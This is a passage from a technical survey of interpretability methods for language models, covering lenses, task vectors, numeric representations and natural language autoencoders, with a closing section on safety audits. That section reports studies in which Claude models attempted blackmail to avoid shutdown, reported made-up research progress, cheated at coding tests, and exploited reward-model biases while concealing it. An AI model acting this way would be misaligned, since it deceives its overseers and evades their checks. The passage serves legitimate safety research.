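The activation at that position therefore specified the output language before it specified the concept. This is evidence against the simple account that the model completes its answer in English and only then selects the output language. It doesn't rule out a final translation step, since the model could select Chinese early and still produce an English word internally before translating it.

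In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's activations over prompts with five input languages and inserted the average at the word to be translated. The correct Chinese word became more likely than when they used a single source prompt. This suggests that the model does not keep a separate version of "book" for each language, since averaging separate versions should have produced a muddle. Averaging over prompts that all had the same pair of languages did not produce this gain. The result held in several other models, including Qwen 1.5 and a smaller Aya model.

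This is good evidence that different languages share a representation of simple concepts, but it doesn't show that the representation is neutral between languages. If Llama 2 converted every word into English internally, the five activations would match and their average would work just as well, even though none of the five input languages was English.

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, leave the same question open. They used models' skill in each of 18 languages to predict how well the models translate between them. For Llama-3.1-8B, scores on a general-knowledge test explained 73.9% of the variation in translation quality, and adding an interaction between the two languages' scores raised this only to 74.1%. This fits a common representation that all translations pass through, but that representation could be English.

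Schut and colleagues used steering to test whether a model's internal space is neutral between languages or favors English. They built vectors for topics such as animals from sentences in different languages, and added them while the model wrote. English vectors worked best, even when the output was in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language should have worked about equally well if the space were neutral. But models are trained on far more English text, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a shared concept. Dumas and colleagues got better results by averaging across languages, which suggests that estimates from one language are noisy. A fairer comparison would use estimates of equal quality from each language.

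### Models trained on more Japanese

If English words appear because of the training data, models trained on different data should give different readouts. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 with two Japanese models of the same size. Swallow is a Llama 2 model trained further on text that is 90% Japanese. LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

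When the answer was in Japanese, readouts from the middle layers favored English in Llama 2, were mixed in Swallow and were mostly Japanese in LLM-jp. In LLM-jp, Japanese was stronger than English when the answer was in Chinese, but English was stronger when it was in French. When Swallow translated, however, Japanese was stronger for French answers than for Chinese ones. These results make it hard to argue that multilingual models in general use English internally, or that each model has a single internal language.

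Differences between the words decoded from Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp don't show how much their activations differ, because their vocabularies differ too. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, Swallow about 43,000 and LLM-jp about 97,000. Llama 2 has no single token for many Japanese characters and must build them from several byte tokens. Decoding could give more Japanese for a model with more Japanese tokens, even if the activations were similar.

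One example suggests that a model's inner language might affect the content of its answer as well as the wording. Zhong and colleagues asked, in Japanese, which month the school term starts in Japan. Llama 2's intermediate layers favored September, when American schools typically start, before the last layers switched to April, while LLM-jp's intermediate layers did not favor September. A larger set of such questions would reveal more than translation tasks do, because the English and Japanese answers would differ in meaning.

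### Changing "big" to "long" in Claude

The *Week 1* notes also point out that English readouts might be a by-product that the model never uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this for one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude, in Chinese, for the antonym of 小 ("small"). Claude answered 大 ("big"), and the Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", Claude answered 长 ("long").

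So in this case, directions taken from English tokens affected a Chinese answer in the expected way. The paper says that Claude "in some sense" thinks in English here. That goes further than the swap can establish. For a single pair of words, the swap formula from the previous section simplifies to

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (c_{\text{big}} - c_{\text{long}})\,(v_{\text{long}} - v_{\text{big}}),$$

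where $c$ is the amount of each word's vector in the activation. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a concept and a common English component, so that $v_{\text{big}} = u_{\text{big}} + e$ and $v_{\text{long}} = u_{\text{long}} + e$. Then

$$v_{\text{long}} - v_{\text{big}} = u_{\text{long}} - u_{\text{big}},$$

and the English component cancels. Real vectors won't split this neatly, but the example shows how a swap between two English words could change only a concept that all languages share.

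A useful control would repeat the swap with the vectors for 大 and 长, or for the corresponding French words, at the same layers and strength. If the English words worked much better than the others, that would support a special role for English. If all worked about equally well, a shared concept would be the better explanation.

The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readout, and Gurnee and colleagues think it represents the language Claude should answer in. The swap didn't change that word, so it doesn't test this interpretation. Their earlier experiment with a Spanish passage gives reason for caution, because Claude still continued in Spanish after they replaced "Spanish" with "French". Nanda thinks the multilingual results could be spurious in several ways, but still leans toward thinking that Claude represents things in English by default.

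### Which anchors exist and how they are spread

A lens with only Chinese tokens would return Chinese at every layer, whatever the model was computing. A mixed vocabulary can also bias the results toward its most common language. If 99 of every 100 anchors were English and all of them pointed in random directions, the top match for pure noise would be English 99% of the time. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing one English word with one Chinese word, but it remains for anyone who reads only the top matches. Some anchors also belong to more than one language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) had to count Japanese and Chinese tokens together because the two languages share so many characters.

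*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) tests how much the choice of anchors matters by reading the same activations with the logit lens, the tuned lens and a method whose anchors are whole languages. The third method models each language's activations at a layer as a cloud of points and estimates which cloud a new activation came from. On questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English far more weight than the other two methods, which favored the language of the prompt.

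Both alternatives are biased. The tuned lens learns to predict the final output, which is usually in the prompt's language. The clouds come from activations on text in each language, so they may mostly detect what language the model is reading. Bayazit and colleagues have no independent record of the model's inner language, if it has one, and say they can't determine which method is right. When they increased the number of candidate languages from 9 to 21, the top language generally received less probability and was less often the prompt's language.

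The spacing of token vectors is easier to correct. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed the direction associated with word frequency from the output vectors, the vectors pointed more evenly in all directions. A researcher could repeat an English-versus-Chinese comparison after removing that direction, and again with all token vectors scaled to the same length. If the English lead disappeared, it would have come from the vocabulary. If it remained, the activation would be more likely to lean toward English itself, though it still might not represent an English word.

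## Operations, numbers and concepts that have no word

Given the pairs "hot, cold" and "big, small" followed by "early", a language model will usually answer "late". To do this, it has to represent the task of giving the opposite. Researchers can extract a vector for this task, and adding it to an unrelated prompt makes the model give opposites there too. The vector represents an operation, so it isn't obvious which word a lens should return for it.

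### Vectors that start a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built such vectors for more than 40 tasks. For each task, they wrote prompts with worked examples and recorded the average output of every attention head at the last position. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task. On these prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten heads (out of 448) with the largest effect across tasks. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

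$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \text{top heads}} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}.$$

Adding a task's vector about a third of the way through GPT-J, on prompts with no examples, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. These figures cover only questions that GPT-J answers correctly when given ten examples. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it wrote "tous les jours".

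The vector for opposites can't simply point from each word to its opposite. If adding $v$ turned "hot" into "cold", it would also have to turn "cold" into "hot", which is possible only if $v$ is zero. The later layers must compute part of the answer, and Todd and colleagues found that the vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers.

Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. To get a vector for "name the capital of the last country in the list", Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item", added the one for "name the capital of the first country", and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The combined vector scored 60% on GPT-J, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from the task and 32% for a prompt with ten worked examples. The same method scored only 6% for translating the last word into French.

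### Which words a task vector decodes to

Early reports suggested that a lens could read such vectors. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the model's whole activation after the examples as the task vector and applied the logit lens to it. In LLaMA 13B, the vector for naming capitals gave "Paris", "capital" and "cities" among its top ten tokens. The vector for translating French into English gave "English", but also "Mason", "gram" and "immer". Hendel and colleagues point out that words describing the task appeared in these lists but never in the prompts, which is good evidence that the activation contains information about the task. But someone who didn't already know the task would have struggled to pick out "English" as the relevant word.

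Todd and colleagues also decoded their vectors, then tested how much the decoded words captured. They searched for a new vector that gave the top 100 tokens the same probabilities as the original did, and used it in the original's place. They then repeated the test, matching the probabilities of all roughly 50,000 tokens.

| Task | Top tokens include | Accuracy with original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
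|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | "lesser", "counterpart", "negate" | 48% | 5% | 40% |
| Capitals | "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris" | 83% | 58% | 29% |
| English to French | Meaningless fragments | 45% | 5% | 42% |
| Plurals | "cards", "stocks", "helmets" | 47% | 23% | 27% |

For opposites and French, the full list of scores preserved most of the vector's effect, but the top 100 tokens preserved almost none. The information was spread over thousands of low-ranked tokens that nobody would read. For capitals, matching more tokens oddly made the vector work less well, but these results varied a lot between runs.

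### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a larger comparison of steering and decoding. It covered twelve tasks, including opposites, capitals, colors, plurals and first letters, with eight phrasings of each, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them.

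Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10% at the best layer and strength, and the logit lens as successful if the correct token was in the top ten more than 10% of the time at its best layer. Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens could read the answer but steering failed. Across the 72 combinations of task and model, it was more common for steering to succeed where the lens failed.

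| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lens found the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens did not find it | 10 | 1 |

Some gaps between steering and the lens were very large. On capitals, steering reached 88% accuracy in the base version of Llama, while the lens scored 5.6%. The paper says that steering did at least as well as the lens on every task in every model, but its own results contradict this in the three cases in the top right of the table.

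The vectors mostly decoded to fragments such as "deo", "aday" and "oman", even for tasks where steering was over 90% accurate. On average, only 0.3–3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. These results are weaker than the earlier ones partly because Nadaf counted only correct answers, so a word that named the task, such as "capital", would have been a miss. The vectors also differ between studies, since Hendel and colleagues decoded whole activations and Todd and colleagues decoded the output of selected heads.

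Nadaf then checked whether a tuned lens would find the missing answers. It failed to in 13 of the 14 cases checked, although the main count has only ten cases. This lens could only scale and shift each entry of the activation separately, so unlike the original tuned lens, it couldn't correct for a rotation between layers. The original version might therefore still find some of the answers. In five of the ten cases, a small neural network trained as a probe did recover the answer, and it did better than on a control task with shuffled labels.

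The comparison has a more basic problem, because Nadaf scored steering on several generated tokens but the lens on the first token, in runs without steering. The logit lens gives the model's own prediction at the last layer, so a score of 5.6% means that the capital was rarely among Llama's ten most likely next tokens even there. Yet one of the eight phrasings was "The capital of {X} is", which a model of this size should complete easily. The test may have looked for the wrong form of the token, such as "Paris" without the space before it, or the answer may usually have come a few tokens later.

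A follow-up measurement supports this. With steering, the lens score for capitals in this model never rose above 7.8%. If the model had been about to output "Paris", that token would have ranked first at the last layer. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, by contrast, steering raised the lens score for colors from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf infers that steering works differently in different model families, but the models could also differ in how soon they give the answer. A fairer test would apply the lens just before the steered model gives the answer and accept every form of the token.

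So the ten cases are weak evidence that models compute answers no lens can read. The evidence that top words don't capture a task vector is stronger, because Todd and colleagues' rebuilding test independently supports that claim. The problem extends to sparse autoencoders. *Query Lens* (2026) reports that many of the directions they learn, especially in early layers, decode to uninterpretable tokens or to tokens with no common theme.

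### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have tokens of their own, so a lens can name them. But a model may store a number in a form that is useful for arithmetic, which the number's name doesn't convey. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. They found that activations for a number $a$ fit a combination of a straight line and four circles:

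$$h_a \approx C\,\Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Here $C$ is a fitted matrix, and each period $T$ contributes one cosine and one sine. The position on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, so 8, 18 and 28 share a position. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even, and the line gives the number's rough size. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, and the researchers also call the version with four circles a helix.

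To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, researchers gave it one addition problem and inserted the activation for a number from a second problem. They measured how much the logit for the second problem's answer rose. The real activation raised it by 8.3, and a version rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.2. A version rebuilt from the nine directions along which the activations varied most, the same number of dimensions as the helix, raised it by 6.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come from the formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

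Storing numbers on circles makes addition a matter of turning. If $a$ is at angle $\alpha$ and $b$ at angle $\beta$, the sum is at $\alpha + \beta$, and

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark find that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for the sum. Later blocks convert that helix into a token.

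A lens that returned the right number at every step would still miss this operation. On the circle with period 10, for example, each digit is 36 degrees from the next. One layer might hold a 4, at 144 degrees, and a later layer might hold an 8, at 288 degrees.

| Operation | What happens to the angle | 4 becomes | 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | Increases by 144° | 8 | 7 |
| Double | Doubles | 8 | 6 |

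Both operations take the activation from (−0.81, 0.59) to (0.31, −0.95), and the lens returns "4" and then "8" each time. A researcher has to try other inputs or examine the layers in between to tell the operations apart. The same readout would fit a model that had memorized the answer.

The helix doesn't capture everything about how these models store numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the nine directions of greatest variation did better than the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. Researchers also disagree about the algorithm models use for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models use many separate rules of thumb in individual neurons, not one general method.

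### Weekdays and line lengths

Days and months repeat, so a circle is a natural way to store them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that can't be reduced to single directions, and found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday.

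The paper also says that the circles reflect continuous time, which would give positions between two days a meaning too. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests another explanation, that the surrounding text shifts the activations for all seven days together. An activation between Tuesday and Wednesday might then be an ordinary Tuesday activation that the context has shifted. To distinguish between these explanations, the study takes text excerpts that end in a weekday, substitutes each of the other days in turn, and subtracts the average of the seven activations from each one. This removes whatever the context adds to all seven.

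Gurnee and colleagues found a related shape in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model stores the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve. Attention heads then turn this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, so that the two line up when little space is left. The model uses this comparison to decide when to start a new line, without needing a word for any of the numbers. This fits the later finding that Claude breaks lines correctly without using the word directions for numbers.

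### Concepts longer than one token

Lenses that read vectors as vocabulary words split longer concepts into pieces. When Claude identifies a prompt injection, the Jacobian lens returns "prompt" and "injection" as separate words, and the reader has to connect them. "Blackmail" appears only as "black". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that this limit explains some of the failed word swaps in Claude.

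The Jacobian lens can't easily include longer words, because the probability of the second token depends on the model having already produced the first. In an appendix to the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues offer a substitute called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers recorded the average activation $\mu_w$ at the end of these passages and computed

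$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Under the idealized assumptions of Stein's lemma, discussed earlier, the result approximates what a Jacobian lens would give for the word.

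On 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens worked well for single tokens but much less well as the concepts got longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length. It also worked better for swapping longer concepts. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude changed its answer from "Russian" to "German" after the researchers swapped Tchaikovsky's template with Beethoven's. Swapping the Jacobian lens vectors that represent the first token of each name didn't work.

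The template lens has several weaknesses. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes returns the final answer too early. A few words appeared near the top of many readouts for no apparent reason, and the researchers removed them from the list. Even at the last layer, the next word was among the lens's top ten words only 67% of the time. Each new word takes a few hundred runs of the model, so nobody could build a template for every phrase.

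A second extension, the oracle lens, works without a preset list of phrases. It uses two extra models. The first learns to convert any phrase into a template vector. The second proposes ten short phrases for an activation and is rewarded when a weighted sum of their vectors is close to that activation. In a test scenario where Claude could blackmail an executive, the oracle lens returned "blackmail him by revealing" at a point where the Jacobian lens could show only "black".

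On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance after a rescaling that evens out the directions, leaving most of it unexplained. The second model could also learn to produce plausible phrases that don't reflect what Claude computes. Gurnee and colleagues reduced this risk by freezing the phrase-to-vector model before training the second model, which prevents the two from developing a code in which phrases lose their ordinary meanings.

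### Chinese tokens that ask what a sentence means

Which concepts have a single token depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's includes many Chinese phrases, including some for processing steps that have no single English token. While replicating the Jacobian lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda's team noticed four such tokens: 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 and 是何含义 (both "what does it mean"), and 这句话 ("this sentence"). They appeared on ambiguous English text such as crossword clues, jokes and lines of verse.

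One example was the line break after "the drummer boy kept the marching column in line,". The sentence looks like ordinary prose until the line ends early. At that point the tokens for "what does it mean" appeared in the readout, followed a little later by "song" and "poem". When the researchers put "A poem:" in front, the "what does it mean" tokens mostly disappeared.

To test whether the directions matter, the team subtracted them from Qwen's activations. Qwen normally recognizes "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but after the subtraction it gave nutrition advice. In a larger test, the team generated 50 replies per prompt, and another language model judged whether each reply recognized the pun, rhyme or wordplay. Subtracting the four directions consistently lowered the recognition rate, while subtracting the direction for a random token had little or no effect.

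These results are preliminary. The team used the strongest subtraction that still left Qwen coherent, and only removing the directions generally had no effect. They attribute this to the lens finding only an approximate direction, so that removing it leaves part of the real signal. But subtracting more of a direction than was present could push Qwen toward literal readings even if it doesn't normally use these directions to resolve ambiguity. An automated search for similar tokens found only a few other promising ones.

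One of those tokens, "gcd" (greatest common divisor), appears in the readout when Qwen works out the lowest common multiple of two numbers. The word describes part of the computation, even though changing its direction did nothing. The researchers built vectors for particular values of the divisor by averaging activations over many problems. For 27 and 90, whose greatest common divisor is 9, replacing the vector for 9 with the one for 3 changed the answer from 270 to 810. This is what a model would give if it multiplied the numbers and divided by their greatest common divisor, because 27 × 90 / 9 is 270 and 27 × 90 / 3 is 810.

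### Adding a word to the vocabulary

If no existing word fits a concept, researchers can add one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They expect models to have some concepts that people lack, and think new words would let people refer to those concepts. The words should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

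To teach a model such a word, they add one token with its own embedding and leave every other weight unchanged. They then collect requests that contain the new word, together with replies that show the intended concept, such as answers of a certain length. Training adjusts only the new embedding $e$ to make those replies more likely. In its simplest form, the objective is

$$\max_e \sum_{(x, y)} \log p(y \mid x, e),$$

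where $x$ is a request containing the word and $y$ is a reply that shows the concept. Because nothing else changes, the embedding has to produce the behavior using abilities the model already has. That doesn't mean the model already had a single concept for it, since the embedding could combine several effects that happen to give the right replies.

In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim taught models new words for flattery, deliberately wrong answers, short replies and other concepts. They asked the models what the words meant. One model said the word trained on wrong answers described replies that lacked complete or meaningful content. To check a definition, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

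A definition can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test compares it with the new word only on the behavior the researchers chose to measure. For example, asking for incomplete answers might produce many errors even if the word's embedding stands for something closer to "confidently false". A definition can also work for the model without helping a person. The researchers found that asking for a "lack" answer made a model reply very briefly, much as the new word for short replies did, although English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "short".

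## Word lists and written explanations in safety audits

Before releasing a model, a company usually puts it in situations where it might misbehave and reads what it writes, including its reasoning. This misses anything the model detects but doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

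Asking the question may have made the model suspicious, so these figures don't show what it represented during the test. Readouts from activations could help if they are accurate and reveal something a careful reader of the transcript would miss.

### Words that appear during a test

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to a blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The lens returned "leverage" and "scandal" while Claude read about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement, and "threatening" and "murder" just before Claude's turn to write.

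Someone summarizing these emails might use the same words without planning any blackmail. "Fake" and "fictional", which appeared early in the prompt, are more informative, because the scenario presents the emails as real. To find out whether recognizing the scenario as fake affected Claude's behavior, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions for 28 such tokens and ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The share of runs in which Claude wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

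If the deletion had no effect and the runs were independent, the probability that all 13 attempts would fall among the edited runs would be about 1 in 10,000. The reason for the effect is less clear, given Nanda's earlier objection that the deletion may have worked partly by keeping Claude from writing the words. In most of the edited runs Claude still refused, usually because blackmail is wrong, so recognizing the test was at most part of the reason for its good behavior.

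In one audit, an automated auditor told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever interested it, and Claude looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and reported research progress that it had made up. Inside the invented results, the lens returned "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that Claude took them for a prompt injection. Without those words, the transcript looks like a model hiding bad news about its developer.

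Nanda wouldn't have thought of that explanation on first reading the transcript, and sees the case as strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses. The case is weaker evidence that the explanation is correct. Gurnee and colleagues write that the recognition led Claude to leave the results out, but Claude could have doubted the results and omitted them for another reason. One way to test this would be to delete the relevant directions and rerun the conversation.

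Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of dishonesty on ordinary coding tasks. They used a model that other researchers had trained on invented documents about cheating at coding tests. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then taught it to cheat, and safety training only partly corrected this. The prompt was a request for a program to check credit card numbers, and the researchers made the model's reply begin with "I". The lens returned "fake", "secretly" and "trick" for this model, and words such as "code" and "request" for a comparison model without this training.

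The deception words were already common after the model had trained on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Text about cheating probably contains many such words, so the readout might reflect the subject of the training documents rather than an intention to cheat on this task. However, reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, as expected if the signal reflected an intention. A useful control would be a model trained on documents that describe the same cheating but condemn it.

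### Training a model to describe activations

The reader of a word list has to work out how the words fit together. Several methods instead have a language model describe an activation in sentences. Patchscopes inserts the activation into a prompt and relies on abilities the model already has. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains a model to answer questions about activations. Its training examples come from conversations in which an instruction reveals the answer, for example by telling the assistant what to talk about. Karvonen and colleagues also trained such models to reconstruct text from activations, and called them activation oracles. Question-and-answer training requires known answers, which nobody has for most of what an activation contains.

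Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by using the activation itself to check the description. Their method uses two models, both made from the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt with the activation in place of one token's embedding, and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description. It consists of the original model's layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned affine map, and it outputs a vector $R(z)$. Training minimizes

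$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbalizer writes two descriptions, from which the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.80, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first, which had the smaller error.

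This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both models on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads an excerpt and writes down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage the explained variance is 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. Penalizing the verbalizer for drifting from its starting point also helps keep the text readable. But the summaries are guesses based on the excerpts alone, so the verbalizer begins by imitating another model's assumptions about what activations contain.

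The two models could still develop a private code in ordinary-looking sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also tested the method on five kinds of question for which they knew what the activation should contain. Scores improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%. Opus 4.6 had the lowest explained variance of the three models but the best score on four of the five tests, so explained variance is a poor way to compare autoencoders from different models. They acknowledge that a language model given the original text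 would probably score highly on all five tests. The results therefore show that the descriptions recover known information, but not that an auditor needs the descriptions.

### What the explanations added for Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, Claude replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch, because the written descriptions of Claude's internal vectors referred to Russian before the word appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". According to the descriptions, Claude suspected that English was not the user's first language. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the language Claude would later use and almost never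 to other foreign languages.

The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the best of the audit cases because the confirmation doesn't depend on reading activations. The descriptions also weren't produced in response to a leading question, whereas an activation oracle asked whether the user seems Russian could guess yes.

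In another test, Claude had to use a calculation tool for a problem whose answer is 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that Claude noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph, which estimates how strongly internal features affect an output, also showed that the earlier answer affected the output more than the tool's did.

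In a similar case, the Jacobian lens returned "hiding" before the tool had responded. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A monitor that raised an alarm at this word would have flagged Claude before it had done anything wrong.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, a formula in the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token's activation, reconstructed both versions, and computed

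$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}).$$

Adding a multiple of $\Delta$ to the activation at that token made Claude give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. This is good evidence that the words about reward corresponded to something Claude used, but it doesn't show that the other sentences in the description are accurate. The behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

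### Good reconstructions from false sentences

The descriptions often contain false statements about the input. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Training can favor such mistakes because the reconstructor has to produce a vector close to the original, and a false sentence can help it do that.

To see how, suppose an activation contains 2 units of a "Korean dynasty" direction, and ignore the scaling to length 1. The phrase "Korean royal history" makes the reconstructor produce 1 unit, which leaves a squared error of 1. Now the verbalizer adds the name of a king who isn't in the passage. The name contributes 0.8 units of the dynasty direction and 0.3 units of a perpendicular direction specific to that king. The new error is

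$$(2 - 1.8)^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.13.$$

A false statement has greatly improved the reconstruction, which shows why a high explained variance doesn't guarantee that each sentence is true. Most errors may not arise from improving the reconstruction in this way. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, which suggests that reinforcement learning isn't their main cause.

To study the errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract every checkable claim about the input and compare it with the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were at least related to the text. They then deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more, on average, than deleting false ones. Deleting related false claims raised it more than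 deleting unrelated ones, which is consistent with the example above. Both patterns were too noisy for judging individual claims.

The researchers found repetition more useful. When they generated descriptions at the last ten tokens of each passage, claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They therefore advise auditors to look for themes that appear at several tokens and to distrust isolated details.

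This advice comes from claims about the input, which an auditor could check by reading it. The claims that matter most in an audit are about what the model believes or intends, and an auditor has no text to check those against. Repetition across tokens may also be weaker evidence for these claims. Neighboring tokens share nearly all their context and the same verbalizer describes each of them, so a systematic misreading would also recur across tokens.

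Other methods help when they draw on different evidence. Sparse autoencoder features generally supported the descriptions, but these features tend to represent broad concepts. An active "deception" feature can support the theme of a description without supporting its account of the deception's target and purpose. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it is much more able than a linear probe to infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can yet trace a sentence to the part of the activation that prompted it.

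### Looking for a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model whose hidden behavior was already known. During training, a separate reward model often scores a language model's answers. An earlier team had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

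An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out what was wrong with the model. It could question the model and use various combinations of tools. To succeed, it had to identify the model's odd habits and also establish that the model knew they exploited the errors of reward models.

Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably observed with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its reply, and found one that attributed the chocolate to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders revealed the chocolate habit but not the reason for it, and didn't reliably improve the success rate.

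The autoencoder's training corpus didn't include the invented documents, but both of its models began as copies of the model under study, which had been trained on those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the autoencoder may be drawing out knowledge stored in the copied weights. The verbalizer might therefore have produced the Oxford study in response to a trace of chocolate in the activation, even if the activation didn't contain that explanation. Such output is still useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it isn't evidence that the model was representing reward models when it wrote the recipe.

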